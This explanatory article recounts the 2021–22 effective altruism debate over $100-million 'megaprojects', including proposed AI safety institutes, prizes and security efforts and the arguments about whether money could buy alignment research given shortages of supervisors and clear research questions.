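# The effective altruism megaprojects debate of 2021–22 and whether AI safety could absorb huge funding

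## Why did effective altruists start looking for $100 million projects in 2021?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and fund the actions that "do the most to contribute to the common good", as Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, put it in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Ben Todd on Choosing a Career and Defining Longtermism*. Its members pay for malaria nets, campaign against factory farming and try to prevent catastrophes such as engineered pandemics. Many also hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists often put AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI, at or near the top of their list.

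In 2021 and 2022 effective altruists argued about "megaprojects". The *Megaprojects* topic page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, defines them as projects that could deploy $100 million or more a year. Elsewhere the word usually means infrastructure, such as a dam or a railway, that costs $1 billion or more. *What You Should Know about Megaprojects and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) put world spending on such infrastructure projects at $6–9 trillion a year, about 8% of global output. An EA megaproject would have been small by comparison, but most EA organisations of the time could not have used more than about $10 million a year.

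In the movement's first years, nobody would have had reason to look for $100 million projects. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd recalled a starting salary of about £15,000, so an extra $100,000 could have paid four people for a year. Then very rich donors arrived. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna decided to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. They gave through their foundation, Good Ventures, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Sam Bankman-Fried, who had gone into trading to donate what he earned, started the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a multi-billionaire by 2021.

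### The money and the people

In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (July 2021), Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to EA causes, up from perhaps $10 billion in 2015. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy accounted for $22.5 billion and the FTX team for $16.5 billion. Everyone else, including regular donors to charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, made up the remaining $7 billion or so. Todd thought the total could easily be off by $10 billion.

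Spending was far smaller, at about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of the $46 billion committed. At a 2020 meeting of EA leaders, the median view was that donors should give away 3% a year, which would be about $1.4 billion. The movement had about 7,400 active members. Todd guessed that their number had grown by 10–20% a year between 2018 and 2020, while the money had grown by about 37% a year since 2015.

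He called the gap a funding overhang, meaning money committed to a cause beyond what its people and projects can currently use well. To illustrate it, he assumed that donors could spend 2% of their capital each year forever, that they would employ 30% of the movement's members, and that each employee would cost $100,000.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
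| Yearly income at 2% | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30% of them | $75 million | $225 million |
| Overhang per year | $125 million | $775 million |

The money grew fivefold, the people threefold, and the surplus about sixfold. These are rough figures, which Todd called "semi-made-up". The calculation counts only the pay of committed members as an expense. The movement's actual spending was already nearly twice that $225 million payroll, because much of it went to people and goods outside the movement, such as bednets. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that donors could invest the surplus or use it to hire outsiders. But in Todd's view, the movement would still miss especially good opportunities that only people who shared the EA outlook would take. One of his assumptions could also have made his estimate of the overhang too low. If donors meant to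 spend down their capital over 30 years, they could withdraw 3–4% annually, and the overhang would be larger.

The total also included money that might never become available. Todd warned that FTX's value "could easily fall 80%" in a market crash or if a competitor displaced it, and that its founders could not sell a large share of their holdings without crashing the price. The founders were then giving only millions of dollars a year. FTX collapsed in November 2022. Much of the excitement depended on FTX, but the surplus did not depend on it alone. An 80% fall would have removed about $13 billion from Todd's total, and by his method there would still have been an overhang of more than $400 million a year.

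On this account, the movement was short of people who could put money to use: researchers to think of large projects, managers to run them, and grantmakers to judge which applicants and projects deserved funding. Todd said that a new donor would typically have to give over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million, to be worth as much to him as one more well-suited person in such a role.

### The case for size

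In a Twitter thread on 5 August, *Effective altruism needs more 'megaprojects'*, Todd (2021) argued that the movement had too many projects designed to spend $10 million a year and too few that could spend $100 million. According to a machine-written abstract of the thread, he compared ten medium-sized projects with three megaprojects that were one-third less cost-effective.

Suppose ten $10 million projects, which spend $100 million in total, do 100 units of good. Three $100 million projects spend $300 million, so at two-thirds of the effectiveness per dollar they would do 200 units, twice as much. They would match the smaller projects even if each dollar did only a third as much good.

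The three large projects also cost three times as much as the ten medium ones. The extra $200 million buys 100 extra units, half as many per dollar as the medium projects produce. That is still worthwhile if the money would otherwise stay invested because nobody was available to spend it, but not if someone could have found twenty more medium projects. Todd thought leaders were scarcer than money, and three projects need fewer leaders than ten. He added that large projects train staff and attract attention, and he found it telling that the biggest EA organisations of 2021 were mostly the ones that had been biggest before 2015.

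A commenter on MichaelA's EA Forum post *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects* (2022) later worked through a fuller example of the same reasoning. Suppose the movement has $2 billion and can always buy one unit of good for $2,000 through a charity resembling GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. It can also buy "Alpha", which costs $100,000 and yields 1,000 units, and "Beta", which costs $100 million and yields 200,000. Alpha is five times as cost-effective as Beta. For $200,000, researchers can find either a second Alpha or a second Beta. If they find another Alpha and the remaining money goes to cash transfers, the total is 1,151,800 units. If they find another Beta, the total is about 1.3 million (the comment gives 1,350,350, but its own inputs add up to 1,300,850). Finding another Beta does more good because it moves $100 million from cash transfers to a more cost-effective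 project. The commenter added a third project, "Gamma", which could absorb $1 billion but is less cost-effective than cash transfers, so it isn't worth funding despite its size.

Todd advised founders to aim for something like cost-effectiveness multiplied by scale. He was commenting on *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable*, a 2021 post in which Khorton doubted that desk-based charities could ever spend $100 million a year. Todd thought research and advocacy groups could often be ten times as cost-effective as large physical projects, in which case a $10 million research group might do as much good as a $100 million operation that delivers goods.

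### Spending is not the goal, and big projects fail

MichaelA objected to the word "megaproject" because it defines projects by their large inputs, which nobody values for their own sake. He pointed to 80,000 Hours, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, all of which cost far less than a megaproject. He thought their expected impact might have justified spending on that scale if it had been necessary, but that getting such results for less money was better.

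He still favoured looking for megaprojects, because many worthwhile things are expensive and a movement that prized efficiency had probably neglected them. People also learn to run large projects by running them. A commenter objected that impact is cost-effectiveness times cost, so doubling either has the same effect. MichaelA replied that doubling the cost also takes twice the staff, who could have been working elsewhere. That seems right, and it matters more for a field short of skilled people than for one short of money.

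The other objection was that very large projects have a poor record. On 6 August, the day after Todd's thread, Nathan Young asked on the EA Forum which EA projects could grow to spend $100 million a year. One commenter warned that megaprojects are notorious for failing and running far over budget, and that a field of study now exists to explain why. The commenter recommended the Silicon Valley pattern, in which companies start tiny and scale up quickly if they work.

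Other users answered that the research in question was about bridges and dams, and that Todd had meant projects about a tenth of the size. But one of them calculated that $100 million a year forever has a present value of about $1.25 billion at an 8% discount rate, which weakens the point about size. Large software projects also have a poor record, so the problem isn't limited to construction. However, Young's question was about projects that could grow to $100 million a year, as GiveDirectly had, and he added a note to say that he did not mean ones planned at that cost from the start. The commenter's worry therefore applied only to projects that must spend $100 million quickly on an untested plan that is hard to change. Most of the ideas in the thread were not like that, although a proposal for underground shelters came close.

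### The word "overhang" and the funding bar

A commenter under Khorton's post wrote that EA founders act as if money is scarce because, in their experience, it is hard to get, whatever the cause. Talk of unspent billions had led some other people to think grants were easy to get.

Todd accepted this point. In October 2021 he gave a talk at a conference in London, which he published through 80,000 Hours as *The growth of effective altruism*, with a note that "funding overhang" had probably been the wrong term to use. He now said that plenty of money was available for any project that could clear the funding bar, the lowest expected cost-effectiveness at which a funder will make a grant. But the bar was high. In global health it was around the level of the Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell rated about 15 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly. Longtermist funders hoped for projects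 at least ten times as effective as green energy research, which was perhaps already one of the better ways to spend money on climate change. Because early estimates tend to fall under closer study, Todd thought a new charity might need to aim for ten times the bar.

Donors could have spent all their money at any time by handing out cash, but they held back because they expected better opportunities to appear or hoped someone would create them. The overhang of unspent money was therefore partly a result of their standards, and a megaproject would have to meet those standards at $100 million a year, which is harder than at $1 million. Todd still wanted people to try, since he thought yearly giving had to rise from about $400 million to more than $1 billion. He admitted that he did not know what the projects should be, and none of the three rough ideas he mentioned in the talk was in AI safety.

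### AI safety in 2019 and the Future Fund

A single $100 million project would have spent about two and a half times what effective altruist donors gave to reduce risks from AI in 2019. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* put that funding at about $40 million, or 10% of a total of $416 million, compared with $185 million for global health. These figures are rough, because Todd based them largely on Open Philanthropy's grants, which he averaged over three years because they were so uneven, and counted only donors who gave explicitly in the name of effective altruism.

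Leading effective altruists wanted AI safety to be a much bigger field. 80,000 Hours valued each engaged member's labour at $100,000 a year and added donations, for a combined $652 million, of which AI received 13%. Respondents to a survey at a 2020 meeting of EA organisations thought it should receive 28%. Closing that gap within the same total would have taken about $100 million a year, the size of one megaproject. Todd had already suggested that donors had been slow to close it partly because nobody had built a professional community for AI safety. Biosecurity had one before EA money arrived, so funders could pay it to do more.

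The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 and meant to test how fast it could give money away. It announced that it would give at least $100 million that year and could in principle manage $1 billion, more than twice Todd's estimate of the whole movement's yearly giving (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Most of the money was Bankman-Fried's. Nick Beckstead ran the fund with a team of Leopold Aschenbrenner, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Their published list of interests began with the safe development of AI, though they said the order did not indicate priority.

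They were particularly keen on "massively scalable projects", meaning ones that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. On the application form, they asked how much a project could plausibly use per year at its maximum scale. The team also considered recruiting founders for projects it wanted to exist, and thought this might become its main work for the year. Its first open round closed on 21 March, after about 1,700 applications.

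## What large AI safety projects were proposed?

Most of the large AI safety proposals of 2021–22 come from three collections of ideas on the EA Forum. The earliest is the thread under Nathan Young's question of August 2021, where fewer than ten of the 56 answers concerned AI. The highest-voted answer was that EA donors could replace the MacArthur Foundation, which was leaving nuclear security after supplying roughly half of the world's non-government funding for nuclear policy. One commenter pointed out that MacArthur had given its $100 million over about five years, so replacing it would take only about $20 million a year.

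One user listed AI safety as a possible megaproject, but thought the movement was already doing it and that the main organisations might have no room for more money. Someone replied that Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, seemed the keenest to grow, and that the field was still far too small to keep up with the companies building AI. Todd's October talk on the 80,000 Hours site had three ideas: a worldwide screening programme for new pathogens, an EA school or university, and filling the same gap in nuclear security.

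In December 2021, Grimm, Hobbhahn and colleagues, in *EA megaprojects continued*, added 17 ideas, ranging from scholarships to a disused coal mine that survivors of a catastrophe could use to restart industry. They did not expect every idea to beat cash transfers or clean energy research. Only one was mainly about AI, although they named AI safety as a subject for some of the research institutions they proposed. A reader asked whose job it was to take such ideas to donors, and another answered that it was nobody's yet. A grantmaker at EA Funds offered $30,000 to $500,000 for good pilot versions.

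The largest collection of proposals came from a competition in which the Future Fund (2022) offered $5,000 for any project idea it liked enough to add to its website. People had a week to enter, until 7 March, and the fund received close to 1,000 entries, about twice as many as it expected. Few of the AI proposals included a budget, so one usually has to judge from comparable costs whether a project could have spent $100 million a year.

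### Researchers and computing power

The largest hiring plan was *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, an entry in the competition. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The proposed institute would employ hundreds to thousands of researchers and engineers to work on alignment full-time, with computing power to rival that of the leading AI companies. It would also hire top researchers away from those companies, partly to slow the companies down. It would pay students stipends competitive with doctoral programmes or entry-level industry jobs. The only criticism in the replies was that the Manhattan Project might be the wrong comparison, because people associate it with offensive weapons.

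Such an institute could easily have spent $100 million a year. Another Forum user assumed that good developers would cost $300,000 a year each, and at that rate 334 staff would cost $100 million before the institute bought any computing power. Finding the staff would have been harder. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the EA movement, later estimated that people had done about 1,560 years of full-time work on AI safety since 2000. An institute of 1,000 people would have matched that in 19 months.

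A user in Young's thread suggested aligning "narrow superhuman models", AI systems that outperform people at particular tasks. The user thought this work could absorb $100 million or more, especially if researchers trained their own large models as well as adjusting existing ones, as the new AI company Anthropic seemed to be planning. That is plausible, because much of the cost of training a large model is computing power, which a funder can buy without first finding hundreds of researchers.

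Greg Colbourn wanted to hire only a few people, at enormous salaries. In his competition entry, *Megastar salaries for AI alignment work*, he proposed paying as much as sports stars earn to winners of the Nobel Prize or the Fields Medal (a top prize in mathematics), champions of intellectual competitions and sought-after engineers. They would work on alignment for perhaps a year and be paid whether or not they solved anything. A longer version, *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023), suggested about $5 million per person, or $100 million for twenty people. A panel of alignment researchers would choose their "dream team", and the fellowship would begin with a two-week retreat. If an employer objected to losing someone for a year, the funder could give the employer an endowment too.

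Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, had already argued that this would not work. He said that people whose genius is easy to recognise tend to come from fields where they quickly learn whether their results are right, and that they might do much worse without such feedback. He thought neither they nor the funders would be able to tell good alignment work from bad. Colbourn accepted that this might be true but wanted someone to test it, and was willing to put in a significant part of his own wealth. He took encouragement from Scott Aaronson, a well-known computer scientist who had agreed to work on alignment at OpenAI after readers of his blog asked what it would take. But Aaronson had known about the problem for years, so his case is weak evidence about people who have never thought about it.

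Colbourn also approached people and organisations privately, but none took on the idea. He was about to publish the longer version when FTX collapsed. By the time he published it in March 2023, he thought a worldwide moratorium on developing human-level AI was more urgent.

### Institutes, universities and a think tank

Grimm and colleagues wanted three to five research institutes modelled on those of Germany's Max Planck Society, whose researchers do not have to teach and can get grants lasting up to ten years. The society spent €2.5 billion on 86 institutes in 2019, or about €29 million each. At that average, three to five institutes would cost €87–145 million a year, about the right size for a megaproject. However, the institutes would also have covered biosecurity, global health, animal welfare and other topics. A single institute for AI safety would have used at most a third of the money.

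Centres at existing universities would have been smaller still. A user in Young's thread suggested more institutes like Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, mainly for AI safety, along with research prizes and conferences. Another user gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as a yardstick. It had started with $55 million for five years, or $11 million a year, so a funder would need about nine centres of that size to spend $100 million a year.

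The December list also included an EA university, with degrees in subjects such as AI alignment. One commenter preferred a department of AI safety at an existing university, because its staff and graduates would benefit from the university's prestige. Another answered that many universities are badly run and promote people for publishing papers, which is a problem if some of the research is too sensitive to publish. Both points seem right. A new institution could set its own rules, but it would need years to build a reputation that attracts good researchers.

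Grimm and colleagues also proposed a large think tank. They noted that the Brookings Institution spent over $90 million a year and the RAND Corporation about $340 million, so policy research can reach the scale of a megaproject. The think tank would study important policy questions, follow legislation in major countries and perhaps build a network of lobbyists. They did not plan it for AI alone. They thought its biggest bottleneck might be a lack of "trusted, senior individuals", which a large budget would not fix.

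### Prizes

A user in Young's thread proposed $100 million a year in prizes for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. Judges would assess how much closer each piece of research had brought people to reading the mind of a human-level AI and understanding its goals. The funder would not have to choose whom to hire. A donor can simply decide to offer that much money, but it is harder to predict how much useful work it would produce.

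Rethink Priorities looked into this in early autumn 2022, in a study of a much bigger prize. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had asked what alignment result would be worth $1 billion, and tentatively said that longtermist donors might pay for one. Zhang wrote in *What Rethink Priorities General Longtermism Team Did in 2022* that the team behind the study existed mainly to help create "longtermist megaprojects". The study was one of a series of quick ones, and its author, who had no other experience of prizes, spent about 16 hours on it.

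The author compared the idea with the Millennium Prizes, which have offered $1 million for each of seven mathematical problems since 2000. Someone had estimated that people had spent a million hours on one of the problems, so the author assumed seven million hours for all seven. The author thought a middling alignment prize might attract a fortieth as much work, and a very successful one, which was given a 5% chance, might attract a quarter as much.

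| | Middling success | Great success |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of research | 175,000 | 1.75 million |
| Increase on all AI safety work since 2000 | about 5% | about 50% |
| Cost per hour, $1 billion prize | $5,700 | $570 |
| Cost per hour, $100 million prize that attracts the same work | $570 | $57 |
| Cost per hour, $100 million prize that attracts 80% of it | $710 | $71 |

The author doubted that a $1 billion prize would attract many more entries than a $100 million one, and favoured the smaller sum or even less. In the middling case, the prize would still be expensive at $570 an hour, compared with $150 for someone who earns $300,000 a year for 2,000 hours. The author conceded that high salaries might be a better use of the money because they secure full-time work. The comparison also assumes that outsiders' hours would be worth about as much as those of people already in the field, which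 the author called "maybe-controversial". If nobody won, the funder would keep the prize money and get the research almost free, though the author expected an unclaimed prize to harm the reputation of a young field.

Rethink Priorities was "mildly excited" about an AI safety prize, but only if it was run especially well. Contestants would need a question whose answer they could show to be right, and judges they trusted. Before launch, nearly all alignment researchers should accept the question, the intended contestants should like it, and a sceptic should have looked for flaws in it. The author leaned towards several smaller problems, preferably in engineering. The author also reported a suggestion from a private conversation that several $10 million contests might be better than one of $100 million, because philosophers, mathematicians and machine learning researchers respond to different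 questions. A bad question could waste contestants' time, or lead them to make AI more capable without making it safer.

Nobody yet had a question worth $1 billion. The field was perhaps too pre-paradigmatic, meaning its researchers did not yet agree on basic questions or methods. For example, a user elsewhere on the Forum suggested a small prize for high scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models answer truthfully. Another replied that the test's creators had picked questions that the model GPT-3 got wrong, so a different model could score better just by making different mistakes. A contestant could also train a model on the answers.

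The study used the Millennium Prizes as a comparison, which its author came to think was a poor choice because mathematicians compete for them partly for prestige. The author would have preferred to start from existing AI prizes. Feedback had also slightly lowered the author's opinion of the prize idea, but the published conclusion does not reflect that. The study also predates the collapse of FTX, which made a $1 billion prize much less likely.

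In September 2022, the Future Fund announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that tested its assumptions about the future of AI, not for solutions to alignment. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead wrote that it was very unlikely anyone would receive the money.

### Influence over companies and the public

The December list had only one idea that was mainly about AI, which was to buy promising machine learning companies. Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million in 2014, and Grimm and colleagues thought other companies might accept a similar deal from an owner who wanted them to work on safe AI. Such companies might also cooperate more readily if developers began to race each other. A user in Young's thread suggested investing in AI companies to influence their decisions, which could be profitable and might not be hard to organise.

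Buying a company at DeepMind's price would take five years of a megaproject's budget. The buyer could later sell the company, possibly at a profit, so the purchase would be closer to reinvesting an endowment than to spending it. This was one of the few proposals that could use hundreds of millions of dollars without hiring many people. But a buyer who wanted real control would need enough money to buy most of the company.

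Someone else wondered about buying up GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and leaving them idle. Another user replied that manufacturers would just make more.

Another proposal was to hire about five film studios to each make a film with a believable AI disaster, to improve public discussion and draw talented people into the field. At $20 million per film, the five would have a one-time cost of $100 million. When another user suggested paying producers to put EA ideas into films and television, someone replied that people might see it as propaganda and that it could backfire. Films about AI risk would carry some of the same danger if viewers learned who had paid for them.

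### Information security

One user wanted to spend $100 million a year on protecting organisations that held dangerous technical knowledge, including Anthropic. The money would pay for about ten world-class security experts and whatever they needed. The user had heard from several organisations that their security was weak, or that they could not find anyone good to improve it.

A supporter wanted to go further and build a secure computer system from scratch, from the chips to the applications. The supporter's cost estimate was the most detailed for any AI-related idea in the thread. Thirty designers of hardware, operating systems and compilers (the programs that turn code into machine instructions) would earn $500,000 each, and 50 developers and testers would earn $300,000 each. Together they would cost $30 million a year, so $100 million would last a little over three years. Even with these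 generous salaries, the project would use less than a third of a megaproject's yearly budget. Making the chips in bulk would cost more, but the supporter expected sales to cover that.

Other users were not sure it would work at any price. One pointed out that a secure operating system helps little if people run insecure programs on it, and that the strict rules for classified work make everyone much less productive. Another noted that large companies would profit enormously from such a system and still had not built one, which suggests that $30 million a year was too low. The supporter doubted that companies would commit $25 million a year for long enough, but reported that security professionals, including some who worked for governments, thought no feasible amount of spending would stop a determined attack by a major state. If they were right, the project could at best have protected AI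 organisations from weaker attackers.

### What the Future Fund chose

Three of the six winning ideas in the Future Fund's competition were about AI, and none of the three called for a huge organisation. Marc-Everin Carauleanu proposed an organisation that would supply training data for any promising alignment project. Elizabeth Barnes proposed a company that would collect careful human judgements, such as whether a critique of an argument was good, because some alignment teams were spending time managing contractors. Beckstead expected to list only one of these two ideas, or a mixture. Mark Xu asked for detailed, realistic stories about how the future might unfold from the present, to help people feel what was at stake.

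Barnes's company had the best chance of becoming large, because she expected AI developers to pay more for good data as their models became more expensive to train. Its growth would then have depended more on customers than on donors.

Three of the 15 honourable mentions, worth $1,000 each, also dealt with AI. Toby Shevlane proposed tools that would let outsiders study powerful models without being able to misuse or leak them. Rumtin Sepasspour proposed money and legal protection for whistleblowers, such as employees of a company building human-level AI without safety measures. The third entry proposed an organisation to defend the interests of digital minds, in case some AI systems turn out to be sentient.

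Neither the proposal for an alignment institute nor the one for megastar salaries won a prize. A commenter found that none of the winning entries posted publicly on the Forum was among the 75 most upvoted there. The Future Fund had been willing to pay more than $5,000 for an exceptional idea but did not find one, and it had already known about most of the ideas it liked.

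## Why did many doubt that money could buy safety research?

Anyone who proposed an institute of 1,000 alignment researchers had to assume that paying 1,000 salaries would produce a matching amount of useful research. Many people on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related site where alignment researchers post, doubted this. Some thought safety organisations could not grow quickly. Others thought much of the extra research would be poor even if the money arrived slowly.

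### How many people does $100 million employ?

In *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable*, Khorton worked out how many staff a desk-based charity would need to spend $100 million. GiveWell spent about $6 million in 2020, excluding money it passed on to other charities, and roughly half went on salaries. If the larger charity also spent half its budget on salaries, at $200,000 per employee including benefits and taxes, it would have 250 staff. The Against Malaria Foundation, by contrast, spent $65 million in 2020 delivering bednets. Khorton concluded that founders who wanted to spend on this scale should deliver something physical and learn to negotiate contracts and manage supply chains.

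A research organisation of 250 people is not large. A commenter pointed out that 19 American universities each spend over $1 billion a year on research and that RTI, a research institute, had a budget of nearly $1 billion. The commenter also mentioned think tanks and Bell Labs. Khorton accepted RTI as a counterexample but thought Bell Labs had spent much of its money on equipment, and added that it would be surprising if EA organisations grew past 5,000 employees. One reply was that a $100 million budget would then leave less than $20,000 per employee.

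The same commenter considered a stronger objection, that a research organisation of this size would fill up with "fake work", but rejected it because much scientific progress happens inside large institutions. The commenter thought Redwood Research had a decent chance of growing past $100 million a year without losing much rigour, though this might take many years and might not be worth doing. In a September 2021 chat that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later published, a participant described Redwood as a couple of months old, with three leaders and perhaps four to six other technical staff. It would have had to grow about thirtyfold to employ 250 people.

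Another user answered that EA organisations differ from universities because they often want staff who understand EA thinking in detail, and few people do. The first commenter thought this would slow growth without capping it, because as a field matures, its researchers break it into clearer problems that people with other outlooks can solve. GiveWell's founders began by working things out from first principles, but by 2021 its work looked much more routine. The other user replied that the debate was about projects for the near future, so speed mattered, and the first commenter agreed.

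In his October talk, Todd applied the point to alignment. A funder in global health can spend a lot quickly by hiring outsiders who already do useful work. Alignment still lacked a professional community, so he thought it needed people who cared about the ideas themselves. There were few such people, and a single charity of the size Khorton described would have employed about 3% of the active effective altruists Todd had counted across all causes.

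### From student to supervisor

An organisation can also hire people without the right background and train them. Charlie Steiner described how this would work in *How to turn money into AI safety?*, a LessWrong post of August 2021. He thought there were enough capable people, so he largely ignored talent and asked where they got stuck. A commenter had met at least two capable people who could not find an opening in AI safety, one of them among France's top machine learning students.

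In Steiner's account, a student usually takes a degree in computer science, mathematics, philosophy or public policy, and learns about AI safety independently because few departments teach it. The student then needs to spend two to five years at a safety organisation, in something between an internship and graduate school. By the end, the trainee should have produced work that is clearly their own, so that employers and funders can judge it. But interns take up the time of the researchers who run the programme, so Steiner wanted donors to pay for these places specifically. The trainee then needs a job, but the few safety organisations each hired only a few people.

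New organisations would create more jobs, but funders want founders with credentials, earlier work and a good reputation among experts, which Steiner called "cred". People mostly earn cred by doing good work at existing organisations, so researchers usually need to work at one before founding their own. Existing organisations can't just hire faster, because a new employee needs supervision from someone who knows the work and has the organisation's trust. Grantmakers who want to hire more grantmakers have the same problem.

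Growth of this kind compounds, but it starts from a small base. Steiner said he could supervise perhaps one person's work. In an invented example, an organisation has 20 trusted researchers who each train one newcomer at a time, training takes three years and nobody leaves. It has 40 staff at the start, 80 after three years, 160 after six and 320 after nine, so it takes nine years to pass Khorton's 250. If each researcher could train two newcomers at once, it would take six. Higher salaries would change neither figure unless they attracted people who could already supervise others. Money spent on course materials or on administrators for training programmes might help more, by shortening the training or freeing supervisors' time.

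All of this limits how fast the field can grow, but not its eventual size. Steiner concluded that organisations should start growing at once, because nobody could produce trained researchers on short notice. *The absorption problem*, written by someone who has led Change.org and GiveDirectly, makes a similar complaint about the whole charitable sector.

An independent researcher explained in the comments why so few people were writing the textbooks and courses that everyone said they wanted. Grants and jobs went to people with good research to show, so spending a year on a textbook lowered a person's chances of staying in the field. The researcher thought a first grant for a year or two was quite easy to get, but saw no plan for long-term funding outside the big labs. Donors could have fixed that problem with money alone, by offering longer grants and paying people to teach.

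### Choosing whom to pay

Steiner said that a funder who offered money for AI safety without any selection would attract a lot of completely pointless applications. Funders therefore look at credentials, read earlier work and ask outside experts, which takes a lot of effort and favours safe choices. Steiner imagined much stronger vetting, in which a grantmaker would talk to an applicant every day for a week instead of for an hour, study a proposal for four days and check every week how the money was being used. Such a funder could back people with no reputation, but it would almost be a research organisation itself and would need many more of the skilled people who were already scarce.

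Lower standards might cost less than strict ones, particularly for small grants. Steiner compared grants made this way to a portfolio of risky shares, which can do well if the shares don't all fail together. One commenter wanted funders to check only that the work was really about safety and that the applicant was not a scammer, and then to pay anyone who sincerely wanted to try. The commenter expected some of the results to be great and the rest to be forgotten. Another joked that funders without a fraud problem weren't giving out enough money, and suggested that requiring a pay cut would filter for idealists.

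A sceptic replied that people would not forget the mediocre work, because nobody could reliably recognise it. The available measures were upvotes and praise from well-known researchers, and people who wanted grants were probably already seeking both. The supporter of looser vetting still preferred to fund too much rather than too little, assuming that most bad grants do no harm. That assumption matters because a movement with billions of dollars unspent can afford to waste some of it, but should not fund work that makes AI more dangerous or leads newcomers into a dead end.

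### A field without a textbook

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought Steiner's plan had a more basic problem, because AI safety was still pre-paradigmatic. In his view, nobody could write a good textbook because nobody knew what should be in it, and training programmes could not grow because it was unclear which skills mattered. Organisations had limited use for more staff because they could not divide the problem into pieces that people could work on in parallel, and an experienced researcher who left to found a new organisation would face the same difficulty. Wentworth responded by writing exercises that teach people how to approach problems they don't understand.

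Steiner replied that training someone requires only spare ideas. He had questions about the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 that he had no time to test, and an intern could start on those. He had also argued in the post that a research group doesn't need a single vision from its leader. A single vision suits engineering, where the parts have to fit together, but the established safety organisations already employed people who worked on very different things.

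Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from Wentworth's premise that nobody knows the right approach, arguing that many people should try different ones without waiting for a textbook or a supervisor. A standard course might even do harm by making everyone think alike. The commenter suggested giving each researcher a different academic literature to search for insights, then holding a tournament in which some players make proposals, others try to break them and judges pick the winners. This would avoid the shortage of supervisors, but the judges would have to recognise good proposals, an ability that Wentworth and the sceptic of looser vetting doubted.

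Funders of AI governance, meaning the policies, laws and institutions that shape how AI affects society, had a similar problem. Luke Muehlhauser, who led this work at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (lukeprog, 2021) that since about 2015 he had struggled to find enough good grants to spend money as quickly as he wanted. He guessed that only a few thousand people in the world were primarily longtermists, and very few of them had the right skills. Most of his grants had therefore supported people who, as far as he knew, did not share the longtermist outlook.

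He could have funded more such people if he had known what to ask them to do. After hundreds of hours of discussion with other experienced people, he found very little agreement, perhaps less than a few years earlier, on which goals were worth pursuing or even on whether faster AI progress would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Research might have settled some of these questions, but he found it hard to define projects that researchers could do usefully even if they were not longtermists.

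The commenter weeatquince was surprised to read that several people had tried to clarify the goals. They had seen hardly any of the usual planning work, such as lists of possible goals, scenario exercises or analyses of different strategies, and had heard from people at longtermist organisations that nobody was doing it. Both accounts may have been right, since long discussions among experts differ from structured planning. If so, a funder could have paid professional planners to try the structured approach.

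### Goodhart's law

Wentworth agreed that funders should back many small teams, and thought there was probably still room for more, but he objected to doing this with very large sums. He based his objection on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide to what people value once they start aiming at it. The EA Forum's page on *Goodhart’s Law* gives the example of a university that promotes researchers for the number of papers they publish. Some respond by publishing flawed papers or cutting one paper into three.

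Part of the problem arises even if nobody games the measure. Suppose a funder gives each applicant a score equal to their true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. An applicant who scores four points above average will then typically be only two points better than average, because high scorers tend to have had lucky errors. For an applicant who scores eight points above average, the typical gap between score and quality grows from two points to four. If applicants also know what raises their scores, they can work on that instead of on the research.

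Wentworth argues that a funder who spends heavily without knowing what good alignment research looks like will reward people who look good to whoever makes the decisions. His argument is about the amount of funding, and giving the same researchers ten more years would not solve the problem unless the time was used to find better ways of judging their work.

Someone answered that scarce money causes more distortion than plentiful money. Each rejection makes an applicant a little more cynical and starts them wondering what funders want to hear, so smaller budgets lead to more rejections and more pretence. At the other extreme, if the United Nations gave everyone in the world a basic income, people could do whatever seemed best to them.

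The reply works if the number of applicants stays the same, but large funds attract more applicants. If a fund that supports 50 out of 100 applicants grows to support 250, and 1,000 people then apply, rejections would rise from 50 to 750. The Future Fund's open round later showed how many people a large fund can attract. A worldwide basic income would avoid the problem because it involves no selection, but nearly all of the money would go to people who do no safety research.

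### Engineers, chips and $1 billion

Some researchers needed more resources. A member of an academic safety lab commented on Steiner's post that the lab had no research engineers and no large cluster of GPUs. It could not train the 2019 language model GPT-2 from scratch, or adapt larger models in a reasonable time. Some of its projects had been waiting for more than a year. Wentworth's worry hardly applies to this lab, because it already had supervisors and knew which experiments it wanted to run. But a lab like this could not have used close to $100 million a year.

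In May 2021, a LessWrong user tried to plan how to spend $1 billion on AI safety over ten years, or $100 million a year. The user thought the biggest problem was taste, meaning the ability to tell useful work from projects by people who are good at getting grants.

| Use | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing organisations | $2 million | $20 million |
| A new alignment organisation | up to $5 million | $50 million |
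| Preparing to secure computing power | $0.4 million | $4 million |
| A reserve to buy computing power | – | $100–200 million |
| A grantmaker to find other opportunities | $3 million | $30 million |
| Grants for the opportunities it finds | $30 million | $300 million |
| Courses, textbooks and students | $6 million | $60 million |
| Total | | $564–664 million |

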